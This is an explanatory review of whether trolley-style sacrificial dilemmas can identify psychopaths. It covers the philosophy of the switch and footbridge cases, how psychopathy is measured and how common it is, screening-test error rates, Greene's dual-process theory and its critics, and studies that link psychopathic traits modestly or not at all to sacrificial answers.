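# Trolley dilemmas as a test for psychopathy

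## The dilemmas, psychopathy and what a screening test must do

A sacrificial dilemma is a story in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. In the best-known examples, the trolley cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can save them by doing something that kills one other person. Philosophers used these stories to test moral principles, and psychologists later used them to study how ordinary people judge right and wrong. Most people refuse to sacrifice the one person when the killing is direct. People with psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a readiness to manipulate others, refuse somewhat less often, and popular writers have claimed from this difference that the trolley dilemma can identify psychopaths. Judging that claim requires knowing how the dilemmas work, what psychologists mean by psychopathy, and what a test must do before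 its result is very informative about the person who took it.

### The switch and the footbridge

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) compared two stories that each involve a choice between one death and five. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. In the second, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for some crime, and a judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Foot assumed that we would tell the driver without hesitation to steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled at the framing, and she wanted to explain the difference.

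One explanation was the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers use. Under this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm one foresees but does not intend. The driver foresees that the man on the track will die, but his plan does not depend on it. If the man survived, the driver would not then kill him. The judge needs his victim to die, so if the hanging failed he would have to kill him some other way. Foot had once thought the arguments for this doctrine conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred a different account, in which the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one man to help others.

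The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, wrote the versions that psychologists now use most. In the switch case, which she called "Bystander at the Switch", the driver has fainted and a passer-by can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. Replacing the driver with a bystander creates a problem for Foot's account. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody, so if killing one were always worse than letting five die, he would have to leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he was allowed to throw it. In the footbridge case, her "Fat Man", the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Everybody she asked said that this would be wrong.

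Thomson argued that the bystander redirects an existing threat onto fewer people by a means, turning a trolley, that does not itself infringe anyone's rights, while shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Psychologists usually point to two differences. The heavy man's death is the means of saving the five, while the workman's is a side effect, and the push takes physical force against a person, while the switch does not.

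The commonly quoted figure for people who refuse to push is "as many as 90%", which Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, took from earlier work by John Mikhail. A much larger study suggests that this is the top of a range. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the choices of 70,000 visitors to a public website. Averaged across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% accepted it on the footbridge. The push was less popular than the switch in all 42 countries, so the direction of the difference is about as well established as findings in this field get, but its size is less certain. The visitors were volunteers, and the researchers estimated that a third of them were young, college-educated men. The questions also differed, since the website asked what a man in a picture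 should do, while Bartels and Pizarro asked students whether they themselves would push. Awad and colleagues also point to data in which acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen for decades, reaching somewhere between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. If willingness to push is treated as a warning sign, about half of all respondents in some groups might show it.

### What "utilitarian" and "deontological" describe

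Most papers call the answer that accepts the harm "utilitarian" and the refusal "deontological". Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everyone's well-being. Deontological theories hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would prevent more harm. A utilitarian who took the footbridge story at face value would push, because five deaths are worse than one, while a deontologist would have grounds to refuse.

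The labels fit the answers, but not necessarily the people who give them. Foot told the driver to steer towards the one man, as a utilitarian would, but she reached that answer by ranking duties. Thomson let the bystander throw the switch while holding that a person's rights outweigh any sum of benefits to others. Somebody else might say yes to the push because a stranger's death does not bother them very much. Bartels and Pizarro complained that the dilemmas cannot distinguish a respondent with a muted aversion to killing from one who cares about everybody's welfare and has thought the matter through. "Sacrificial answer" is a safer name for accepting the harm because it implies nothing about motive, and the opposite answer can be called a refusal.

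### What psychologists mean by psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder construct, a pattern of traits that researchers have found useful to group together. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) includes in it manipulation of other people, callous disregard for their rights, a craving for stimulation, poor control of anger, and impulsive and persistent antisocial behaviour. Much of the modern idea goes back to Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who in the 1940s described people who appeared normal, superficially charming and intelligent but seemed to lack remorse, shame and the capacity to love. Cleckley did not think crime was central to psychopathy. In his view, some psychopaths never break the law and many criminals are not psychopaths.

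Prisons usually assess psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare, influenced by Cleckley, published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40. The items fall into four groups, which Ramos, Lomba and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women*, list as interpersonal (superficial charm, grandiosity), affective (shallow emotion, no guilt), lifestyle (impulsivity, irresponsibility) and antisocial (early conduct problems, varied offending). Hare developed the checklist on prisoners, and some items reflect this. Juvenile delinquency and revoked parole both add points, so callous people with clean records tend to score lower than those with criminal records.

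A score of 30 is the most common cutoff for calling someone a psychopath, though in Europe the cutoff is often 25. In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, one man out of 35 reached 30 and four more scored between 25 and 29, so using the lower cutoff would raise the number classified as psychopaths from one to five.

Outside prisons, researchers mostly rely on questionnaires in which people rate themselves. For example, the students in Bartels and Pizarro's study said how far they agreed with statements such as "I like to see fist-fights". The resulting trait score measures how much of the pattern somebody has compared with other people. A student near the top of such a scale has strong psychopathic traits for a student, but a trained rater with access to that student's records might not give a score anywhere near 30. Most of the evidence favours treating psychopathy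 as a matter of degree, so any line between psychopaths and everyone else is a convention. The word "diagnosis" is also loose here. Psychopathy Is' *Screening Tests for Psychopathy and Other Disorders of Aggression*, a page of self-assessments for the public, points out that neither of the manuals clinicians diagnose from lists psychopathy as a disorder.

One of those manuals, the American DSM-5, lists antisocial personality disorder and treats it as a synonym for psychopathy. Chinchilla and colleagues reject this, with good reason. *Antisocial personality disorder and therapeutic pessimism* explains that the disorder is defined largely by conduct, such as law-breaking, deceit, recklessness and aggression, whereas the PCL-R also covers callousness, grandiosity and shallow emotion. Many people therefore meet the criteria for the disorder without being especially psychopathic. Chinchilla and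 colleagues use one third as a conservative estimate of the share who are psychopathic. *Serious mental disorder in 23000 prisoners*, a review of 62 surveys, found antisocial personality disorder in 47% of male prisoners and 21% of female prisoners, far more than score 30 or above on the PCL-R. A trolley-dilemma study of antisocial prisoners is therefore not necessarily a study of psychopaths, though the two are easy to confuse.

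### How common it is

The most complete estimate for people outside prison comes from *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), a meta-analysis of 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults. The table gives its main results and the averages it cites from earlier prison research.

| Population | Instrument | Share with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| General adult population | All | 4.5% |
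| General adult population | PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% |
| General adult population | Other instruments, mostly questionnaires | 5.4% |
| Community samples | All | 1.9% |
| University students | All | 8.1% |
| Male prisoners | PCL-R or a version of it | About 15–25% |
| Female prisoners | PCL-R or a version of it | About 10–12% |

The figures for the general population are all imprecise. The individual samples behind the 4.5% range from 0% to 21%, and the 95% confidence interval around the 1.2% runs from 0% to 3.7%. Chinchilla and colleagues cite a lower figure, 0.7%, for Great Britain. The 1.2% is the figure to compare with the prison rates, because prison researchers nearly always use the PCL-R or one of its versions. On that comparison, psychopathy is roughly ten times as common among prisoners as among the public, with higher rates in North American prisons than in European ones.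 Ramos and colleagues gave similar figures in 2026, 10.3% for imprisoned women and 15% to 30% for imprisoned men.

The 8.1% for university students is somewhat suspect, because it may reflect the questionnaires that students usually fill in rather than the students themselves. The two effects are hard to separate with only 16 samples, though when the meta-analysts entered both in one model, the type of sample still made a difference and the type of instrument just missed statistical significance. Either way, a psychologist who tests undergraduates with a questionnaire will classify a several times larger share of people as psychopaths than one who uses the PCL-R on the general public.

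### What a screening test needs

A screening test quickly sorts many people into those who need a closer look and those who do not. It is cheaper and cruder than the full assessment it stands in for, so it must first be checked against that assessment. A trolley test would need a reference standard, an answer that counts as psychopathic, a cutoff, known error rates, some resistance to faking and a link between answers and conduct. The following sections cover why anyone expected the test to work, then take up these requirements in turn.

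The reference standard is the measure used to decide who really has the condition. The PCL-R is the obvious candidate, and the 2021 meta-analysis calls it the gold standard. Psychopathy Is disagrees, arguing that every validated measure has weaknesses and suits some settings better than others. This disagreement makes it harder to validate a new test, because agreement with a student questionnaire is weaker evidence than agreement with a rater who has read the files.

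Next, the test's designers have to decide which response counts towards psychopathy, known as the keyed answer. Throwing the switch can't be the keyed answer, because about four in five people say they would do it. The push is the natural choice, but it works only to the extent that ordinary people refuse it. The test also needs a cutoff. With a single yes-or-no story, the answer is itself the cutoff, but one answer is weak evidence about anybody, and a reliable test has to give much the same result when the same person retakes it. Researchers therefore tend to use a set of stories (Bartels and Pizarro used 14), and then have to decide how many sacrificial answers put someone over the cutoff.

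Four terms describe a test's error rates. Suppose that 100 people take a new test, and a careful assessment has already shown that ten of them have the condition. The test flags eight of those ten and nine of the 90 who do not have it.

- The base rate is the share of the tested population that really has the condition, here 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags: eight out of ten, or 80%.
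- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears: 81 out of 90, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. The test flagged 17 people and was right about eight of them, which makes about 47%.

So the test gets 89 people out of 100 right, yet a person it flags is slightly more likely to be well than not. That person would want to know the test's positive predictive value, the chance that someone it flags has the condition. This value falls as the condition gets rarer, even if the test doesn't change. Prevalence therefore matters a lot for a test that someone might try on a job applicant or a date.

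People taking a screening test may also fake good, meaning they answer so as to look better or more normal than they are. A PCL-R rater can check what a person says against the files, but answers to a trolley question can't be checked this way. Psychopaths, who are supposed to lie easily, may have little trouble guessing which answer sounds respectable.

Finally, a screening test's score should be related to how people actually behave. Trolley dilemmas are hypothetical, unlike consequential dilemmas, in which the choice really affects someone. Chinchilla and colleagues describe behavioral evidence for established measures of psychopathy. Among civil psychiatric patients followed for a year, 50% of the psychopathic patients committed a violent act, compared with 22% of the others. Still, half of the psychopathic patients committed no violent act that year, and Psychopathy Is warns that no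 psychopathy score can settle what a particular person will do. A trolley test would need similar evidence, from research comparing people's answers to the dilemmas with how they had treated real people.

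## Who proposed the test and why it was expected to work

The idea that the footbridge question can identify psychopaths comes mainly from books, videos and news stories. Psychologists have mostly used sacrificial dilemmas more narrowly, to compare groups of people whose emotional responses may be weaker than usual, and some teachers use them to introduce psychopathy in class. All these uses rest on one theory about why most people refuse to push.

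### What popular writers claimed

Kevin Dutton, a research psychologist at Oxford, wrote in *What Psychopaths Teach Us about How to Succeed* (2012), adapted from his book *The Wisdom of Psychopaths*, that psychopaths settle the switch case as easily as anybody else and are also "perfectly happy to chuck the fat guy over the side". He claimed that when the question changes from the switch to the push, a brain scanner would show a normal person's amygdala, a small structure involved in emotion, lighting up "like a pinball machine", but would show "only darkness" in a psychopath. He repeated this in a video for the website Big Think, which invited viewers to take the test and place themselves on "the psychopathic spectrum". An accompanying article, *Are You a Psychopath?*, added that 90% of normal people refuse to push, which is the top of the published range.

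Dutton credited the finding to Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, but gave no sample size, percentages or study title. Greene did study trolley dilemmas, but the evidence he listed for his theory in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009) included three studies of neurological patients and none of psychopaths.

Glenn, Raine and Schug (2009), in *The Neural Correlates of Moral Decision-Making in Psychopathy*, ran the experiment that best fits Dutton's description. They scanned 17 community volunteers, whose PCL-R scores ran from 7.4 to 32, while they judged a set of dilemmas that included the footbridge. Those with higher scores showed less activity in the amygdala during the emotional dilemmas. This gives Dutton's account some support, but a gradual trend across 17 people is far from "only darkness". The volunteers' answers fit his account less well.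 In a follow-up letter, *Increased DLPFC activity during moral decision-making in psychopathy*, Glenn, Raine and colleagues (2009) reported no significant relationship between psychopathy scores and the share of sacrificial answers, even after adding more people from the same population. They called their findings preliminary, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference, but they did not see psychopaths pushing without hesitation while everyone else held back.

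An interviewer on the podcast *Psychopathy's Bright Side* (2012) asked Dutton how anyone knows that answers given in a scanner carry over to real life. Dutton conceded there was "no absolute proof".

The second wave of publicity came in 2017, when *This riddle could reveal whether someone is a psychopath or not* (Petter, 2017) told readers of the *Independent* about "one recent study", which was Bartels and Pizarro's, by then six years old. Petter had drawn on a post by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, *The Question That Reveals If Someone Is A Psychopath*. Bartels and Pizarro had found that students who accepted more sacrifices tended to score higher for psychopathy, but they diagnosed nobody. The headlines suggested that people who push may be psychopaths, which doesn't follow from the finding that people with more psychopathic traits push more often.

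Petter and Dean both quoted Bartels on a "flaw" in the dilemmas and took him to mean their use as a test for psychopathy. But Columbia Business School's press release, *Antisocial Personality Traits Predict Utilitarian Responses to Moral Dilemmas* (2011), shows that he was criticising psychologists who treated the sacrificial answer as correct and refusal as a mistake. By that standard, the more callous and manipulative students in his sample would have been the best moral judges. His reason was that callous and caring people can give the same answer, which is an equally strong objection to using the dilemmas to test for psychopathy. Both articles included this argument, which is the main one against the test.

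### Use in research and teaching

Researchers have used the dilemmas to look for signs of emotional deficit in many groups. In *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012) gave 50 scenarios to 20 alcohol-dependent patients and 20 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. The patients gave more sacrificial answers. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* applies the same reasoning to people who have trouble recognising their own feelings. It also lists earlier studies in which patients with traumatic frontal-lobe injuries, or with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes, accepted more sacrifices than healthy people did. A 2026 pilot study, *Moral decision-making in real and sacrificial contexts*, extends the method to mild cognitive impairment. *Neural networks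 underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy* notes that some researchers have also recommended the dilemmas for studying psychopathy.

These studies compare group averages, which is a much weaker use of the dilemmas than labelling one person a psychopath. They also make such labelling harder to justify. If drinkers, dementia patients and people with head injuries all accept more sacrifices than average, a sacrificial answer is at best a sign that a person's emotional response may have changed, and psychopathy is only one possible explanation.

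*Psychopaths Are Utilitarian*, a lesson plan on the publisher Macmillan Learning's website, has the instructor pause Dutton's video after each story so that students can decide what they would do. Students keep their answers to themselves, so nobody gets a score. The exercise's weakness is that it presents Dutton's account as settled fact, including the claim that, to a psychopath, pushing the stranger feels no different from flipping the switch.

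None of these writers, researchers or teachers names a test used in clinics, courts or hiring that scores answers to trolley dilemmas. The "test" they describe has no manual, no agreed set of dilemmas and no cutoff score.

### Greene's theory and the prediction

The expectation that psychopaths would answer differently comes from Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment. Greene wanted to explain why people who would throw the switch refuse to push a man off the footbridge. In his account, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off an automatic negative emotion, while slower, deliberate reasoning compares five deaths with one and favours the push. On the footbridge, the emotion usually overrides the reasoning. The switch sets off a weaker emotion or none, so most people choose to save the five.

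Greene and his colleagues first tested this in 2001 with a brain scanner. Scanner data are too noisy to compare just two stories, so they wrote a set resembling each case. They called a dilemma "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group by some means other than deflecting an existing threat, and "impersonal" otherwise. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain regions that the researchers linked to emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in regions they linked to working memory. People also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, as if they first had to overcome some resistance.

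If this is right, someone with a faulty alarm should accept the push more often than other people but answer the switch case much as they do. Psychopaths seem likely to have such a fault. In *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, Blair (2007) proposed that healthy people learn, through the amygdala, to associate harming others with the victims' distress. The amygdala passes this expectation of distress to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and it steers people away from doing harm. According to Blair, both regions work badly in psychopaths.

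### The patients with brain damage

The most direct evidence for the prediction came from patients with brain damage rather than from psychopaths. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. All had suffered the damage as adults, four from a burst aneurysm and two from surgery to remove a tumour. Their intelligence was largely intact, but they sweated less than normal when looking at disturbing pictures. Using interviews and family reports, a neuropsychologist rated nearly all of them as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose brain damage lay outside the areas important for emotion.

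All participants answered the same 50 scenarios, which included 18 non-moral scenarios, 11 impersonal moral dilemmas and 21 personal ones. The three groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal scenarios, but the six patients accepted the harmful action in the personal dilemmas more often than either comparison group.

The researchers then split the personal scenarios into two sets. In eight, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the comparison groups refused almost unanimously, and all six patients refused too. The other 13 involved a terrible act that served a greater good, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people, and in every one a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group accepted. The odds that a patient would accept, meaning the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, were 4.7 times those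 of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged patients. Greene later described this as about five times more sacrificial judgments, which overstates it. If healthy people accepted 20% of such sacrifices, odds 4.7 times as high would mean the patients accepted about 54%, less than three times as many.

Koenigs and colleagues concluded that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible, and relied on these rules when no emotion guided them. That would explain why they refused to abandon a baby for convenience but would smother one to save a group. It also makes them an odd model for Dutton's psychopath, who is supposed to be ruthless in general. The study had only six of these patients, and the comparison with healthy people only just reached statistical significance, but several other teams have also found more sacrificial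 answers in patients with similar damage.

Damage elsewhere in the brain can have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, accepted fewer sacrifices than healthy people. Their skin responses also showed more emotional arousal during the task. Together, the results from the two groups of patients are fairly good evidence that emotion affects the answers, whatever the exact mechanism.

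### From brain damage to psychopathy

The inference from these patients to psychopaths is weaker. Glenn and colleagues suggested that their own volunteers might not have answered like the patients because the brain regions involved in psychopathy only partly overlap with the damaged ones. They added that the brain differences in psychopathy are much less pronounced than a lesion, so any effect on moral judgment is probably smaller.

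They also found that volunteers with higher psychopathy scores had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that Greene connects with deliberate reasoning. One explanation is that psychopathic people reason out which answer society considers appropriate, and so give much the same answers as everybody else without feeling the emotion behind them. Another is that emotion matters more for motivating people to act on their moral judgments than for forming those judgments, so psychopaths would mostly give normal answers but fail to act on them. If either explanation is right, a trolley test would work very poorly, because the answers would not show a real deficit.

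Fagan, Kofler and colleagues (2020) tested the supposed mechanism directly in a paper whose title begins *Somatic Marker Production Deficits*. They measured undergraduates' skin responses while they worked through moral dilemmas. If a weak emotional alarm leads people with psychopathic traits to accept more sacrifices, weak bodily arousal should account for the link between the two, but it did not. Skin conductance is a crude measure of emotion, so the result rules out the simplest version of the explanation but not some other emotional difference. The link itself is also modest, and Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, describe the findings on it as generally inconsistent.

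### Objections to the dual-process theory

In 2009 a team led by Jonathan McGuire reanalysed the 2001 response times behind Greene's theory and showed that a handful of stories had produced the delay in approving harm. In these stories the harm had no good justification, so nearly everybody rejected it quickly, which made approval look slow by comparison. In dilemmas that posed a real conflict, approving took no longer than refusing. Greene accepted this and called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work", but argued that newer evidence supported his theory without the faulty data.

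His main replacement was an experiment in which people judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed their sacrificial answers but did not change the speed of their refusals, as expected if only the sacrificial answers need deliberate thought. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the whole theory, point out that the theory also predicted the task would make people give fewer sacrificial answers, and it did not. They cite a larger study by Gustav Tinghög and colleagues, with over 1,400 participants, in which neither a distracting task nor time pressure changed how often people accepted a sacrifice.

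They also describe an experiment by Bence Bago and Wim De Neys, who asked people for the first answer that came to mind and then for a considered one. People accepted the sacrifice both times in about 74% of cases and switched from refusing to accepting in about 11%. So when people's considered answer was to accept the sacrifice, it had also been their first answer nearly nine times out of ten. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept a sacrifice only after reasoning has overruled their emotions.

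Quinlan and Cohen's deeper objection is to how researchers interpret the answers. Many count a yes as the product of reasoning and a no as the product of emotion, then use the counts as evidence about those processes. This works only if people have no other way of deciding, each process always leads to its own answer, and neither produces mistakes. If half of a sample accepts a sacrifice, half may have reasoned while the others followed their emotions, but the same split would appear if everyone had guessed. Researchers make the same kind of inference when they treat a yes on a psychopathy test as evidence of missing emotion.

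The brain scans have a similar weakness. Regions such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex are involved in many mental processes, so activity there doesn't show which process was taking place. The 2001 study also compared brain activity between types of story, not between people who said yes and people who said no.

The patient study drew criticism too. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional philosophers to classify its dilemmas. The philosophers judged that only 48% of the personal ones, about ten of 21, offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option, whereas Koenigs and colleagues had counted 13 as involving serious conflict. The main result probably still holds, since the patients were more willing than both comparison groups to endorse the harmful act on all 13, but the labels for the answers seem less reliable.

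Quinlan and Cohen go further and call the theory unfalsifiable. This is hard to reconcile with their list of failed predictions, unless its defenders change the theory after each failure, as they accuse Greene of doing. The accusation has some merit, because after conceding that sacrificial answers were not slower overall, Greene suggested that an additional process speeds them up in people who give them often. Still, he abandoned the response-time evidence when someone showed that it was wrong, and he named other results that he thought the theory had predicted. Cohen also developed the rival theory that the critique recommends, so he is not a neutral judge. A 2026 study, *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, still presents Greene's account as the standard model, while the pilot study on cognitive impairment warns against matching each kind of answer to one kind of process.

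### What survives without the theory

The prediction that callous people will push more often does not need two competing systems. In Quinlan and Cohen's preferred alternative, psychological value theory, people use a single process to weigh how much they value each option, with some random error. They are especially keen to avoid killing someone wrongly, which biases them towards doing nothing. A person who minds killing less should have a smaller bias and accept the push more often, as Greene's theory also predicts. The brain-damage results do not depend on two competing systems either, nor does the finding of Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Cold or calculating?*, that brain activity during sacrificial judgments of this kind reflects a reduced aversion to harming people.

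If the theory is wrong, we can't confidently infer what a person is like from their answer. Saying yes no longer shows that they lacked the usual emotional reaction, or even that they weighed the outcomes. Psychological value theory also allows cultural norms to shift the bias towards doing nothing, so under that theory a person's willingness to push may reflect where they grew up and have little to do with how much they mind killing.

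## What students and online volunteers answer

Most of the people psychologists have tested were students or online volunteers without a diagnosis. Studies usually find that those with stronger psychopathic traits accept more sacrifices, but the link is modest, and its size depends a great deal on which dilemmas the researchers use.

### Bartels and Pizarro's experiment

Bartels and Pizarro paid 208 undergraduates, 101 of them women, $3 each to answer 14 sacrificial dilemmas in random order and fill in a set of personality questionnaires. After each dilemma, the students marked on a scale how strongly they leaned towards or against the harmful act.

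The psychopathy questionnaire had 30 statements. A second, with 20 statements, measured Machiavellianism, the tendency to be cynical, emotionally detached and manipulative. A third had 18 statements about whether life has meaning. Bartels and Pizarro included it because someone who sees little meaning in life might treat killing one person to save five as simple arithmetic.

Students who scored higher on any of the three traits gave more sacrificial answers. Across all 14 stories, the correlation with sacrificial answers was .38 for psychopathy, .35 for Machiavellianism and .21 for finding life meaningless, where 0 means two scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise in perfect step. When Bartels and Pizarro put all three traits into one model with gender and the wish to look good, psychopathy and Machiavellianism contributed equally and meaninglessness contributed almost nothing. So even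 on this evidence, the dilemmas are about as good at identifying Machiavellian people as psychopathic ones.

A correlation of .38 is fairly large for personality research, but it reflects a difference of degree between people who mostly refuse to sacrifice anyone. Only a minority of the students with high psychopathy scores favoured sacrifice overall, and the same was true of high scorers on the other two scales. A test that flagged everyone who leaned towards sacrifice would therefore miss most of the students with high psychopathy scores.

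### How much one story reveals

Popular versions of the test use one story, or at most two, so the correlations for single stories matter more than the .38. The table lists these correlations in order of size and marks the stories in which the respondent is one of the people who will die without the sacrifice.

| Story | What the respondent would do | Own life at stake | Correlation with psychopathy |
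|---|---|---|---|
| Trespassers | Kill a friend to appease a clan whose burial ground the group camped on | Yes | .37 |
| Submarine | Shoot an injured crew member to save oxygen | Yes | .33 |
| Hostages | Execute a fellow hostage so that terrorists free the rest | Yes | .33 |
| Plane crash | Sacrifice a boy so that the other survivors can eat | Yes | .26 |
| Prisoners of war | Pull the chair from under a fellow prisoner at the gallows | Yes | .26 |
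| Baby | Smother a crying baby while hiding from soldiers | Yes | .26 |
| Liferaft | Throw an injured passenger overboard | Yes | .24 |
| Surgery | Take a healthy patient's organs to save five others | No | .22 |
| Spelunkers | Use dynamite on a man who is blocking the way out of a cave | Yes | .21 |
| Soldiers | Leave a trapped soldier behind | Yes | .21 |
| Footbridge | Push a large stranger in front of a train | No | .20 |
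| Bystander (the switch) | Divert a train towards one workman | No | .16 |
| Fumes | Divert deadly fumes towards one patient | No | .09 |
| Derailment | Divert a train so that it derails and kills a man in his hammock | No | .06 |

The three stories about runaway trains ranked eleventh, twelfth and last. The correlations for Fumes and Derailment were too small to distinguish from zero.

A correlation of .20 is not much use for judging one person. If both scores follow a bell curve, a student in the more psychopathic half of the class would have about a 56% chance of also being in the half more willing to push, compared with 50% by chance. With all 14 stories, the figure rises to about 62%.

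The full set does better because each answer partly reflects things unrelated to callousness. For example, somebody might refuse to push because they doubt that a body could stop a train, which doesn't matter in the liferaft story. Averaging over many stories cancels out some of these quirks. The typical single story had a correlation of .23, against .38 for the whole set, so anyone who relies on the footbridge alone loses about half of an already modest signal.

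The table also suggests that the famous stories are poorly suited to detecting psychopathic traits. The nine stories in which the respondent's own life is at stake have an average correlation of .27, while the other five average .15. Students with psychopathic traits may have been especially willing to kill to survive, which differs from being willing to kill for the greater good. Bartels and Pizarro didn't design their set to separate these motives, and the stories differ in other ways. Smothering a baby, for instance, is more gruesome than throwing a switch. Gruesomeness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the push and the forced transplant are also gruesome and have correlations of only .20 and .22.

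Bartels and Pizarro also looked separately at the seven of the 14 stories that Kahane and Shackel's panel of philosophers had accepted as real conflicts between a utilitarian and a deontological option. The correlation for those seven was .30, and Bartels and Pizarro reasonably took this as confirmation, since the link remained. But the three stories with the highest correlations, Trespassers, Submarine and Hostages, are not among the seven, so some of the original .38 may have come from stories that are poor tests of a preference for saving more lives.

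### Later studies of people without a diagnosis

Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010), in *Moral identity in psychopathy*, found a similar link in an older group. Their 214 respondents were visitors to a research website. Their average age was 34, and 61% had a college degree. They filled in the Levenson scale, a 26-item questionnaire about psychopathic traits, and answered either six or ten dilemmas.

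The researchers rewrote each story in a hands-on and a remote version with the same deaths. In the hands-on version of the baby story, the parent smothers the child. In the remote version, the parent turns on a noisy furnace that will hide the crying but overheat the child's room. Each person saw only one version of each story. Respondents approved of 58% of the remote killings and 36% of the hands-on ones.

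People with higher psychopathy scores approved more often. The standardised coefficient was .27 after allowing for age, gender and education, and it can be read much like a correlation. The coefficients for hands-on harm (.24) and remote harm (.23) were nearly the same. This fits poorly with Greene's theory, which predicts that a weak emotional response should matter mainly when the harm is hands-on. Greene could reply that overheating one's own baby is upsetting enough to trigger that response even from another room.

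The same respondents also rated how central traits such as kindness and honesty were to their sense of self. The coefficient linking these ratings to psychopathy was −.57, about twice as large as for the dilemmas. The comparison is not quite fair, because two questionnaires about oneself are likely to agree more closely than a questionnaire and a set of stories. Still, in a group that answers honestly, asking people directly whether being a good person matters to them would identify callous people better than the dilemmas would.

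Takamatsu (2018), in *Turning off the empathy switch*, tried to identify which part of callousness produces the link between psychopathy and sacrificial answers. In the study, 170 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, answered six dilemmas. Primary psychopathy, the callous and manipulative side of the trait, had a correlation of .18 with sacrificial answers. Low empathy for the person who would die had a slightly stronger correlation (.22), while a general lack of sympathy for unfortunate people had a weaker one that was not statistically significant. Once Takamatsu took empathy for the victim and for the people saved into account, psychopathy had no separate connection with the answers.

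Takamatsu also asked respondents to imagine that they had carried out each sacrifice, and to rate how much they agreed that it was immoral because it broke a principle people have to follow. Agreement correlated with sacrificial answers at −.57, about three times as strongly as psychopathy did. People may have adjusted their principles to fit the choice they had just made, but a sacrificial answer seems to be a much better indicator of someone's views on moral rules than of psychopathy.

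Patil (2015), in *Trait psychopathy and utilitarian moral judgement*, traced the link to a weaker aversion to the harmful action itself. Djeriouat and Trémolière (2014), in *The Dark Triad of personality and utilitarian moral judgment*, traced it to differences in honesty and humility and in concern about harming people. (The Dark Triad consists of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism.) These explanations are compatible, because a callous person is likely to differ from others in all these ways. Both rest on correlations among the same people's answers, so they cannot establish which trait causes which answer.

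Other studies have found a weaker link. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* reports a correlation of .12 in a Chinese sample. In *Moral decision-making and psychopathy*, Pasion, Teixeira and colleagues gave 388 Portuguese volunteers five dilemmas involving remote harm and found that three psychopathic traits together accounted for about 7% of the variation in answers. They also cite a 2016 meta-analysis that put the overall correlation at .16. Bartels and Pizarro's correlation of .38, which the headlines were based on, is the highest of these results.

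### A large study that found no link

David Dickinson, an economist at Appalachian State University, reported a much larger study in *Dark versus Light Personality Types and Moral Choice* (2023; published in a journal in 2025). He registered his hypotheses before collecting data, so he could not choose them to fit the results. One was that people with dark traits, particularly psychopathy and Machiavellianism, would give more sacrificial answers.

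Dickinson recruited British and American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 2,463 who passed his attention checks. They rated themselves on four dark traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism) and three "light" ones, such as faith in humanity. They then answered six versions of the switch story that differed only in the numbers. In the first four, pulling the lever would save five people but kill one, save two but kill one, save five and kill no one, or save one and kill no one. In the last two, it would kill as many people as it saved, either five or one. His main score was the share of the first four versions in which a person pulled the lever.

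Kinder people, as measured by a five-point scale of light traits, were slightly more likely to pull the lever, the supposedly psychopathic answer. Each extra point on the scale went with a rise of about three percentage points in the share of levers pulled. Dark traits did not predict this share.

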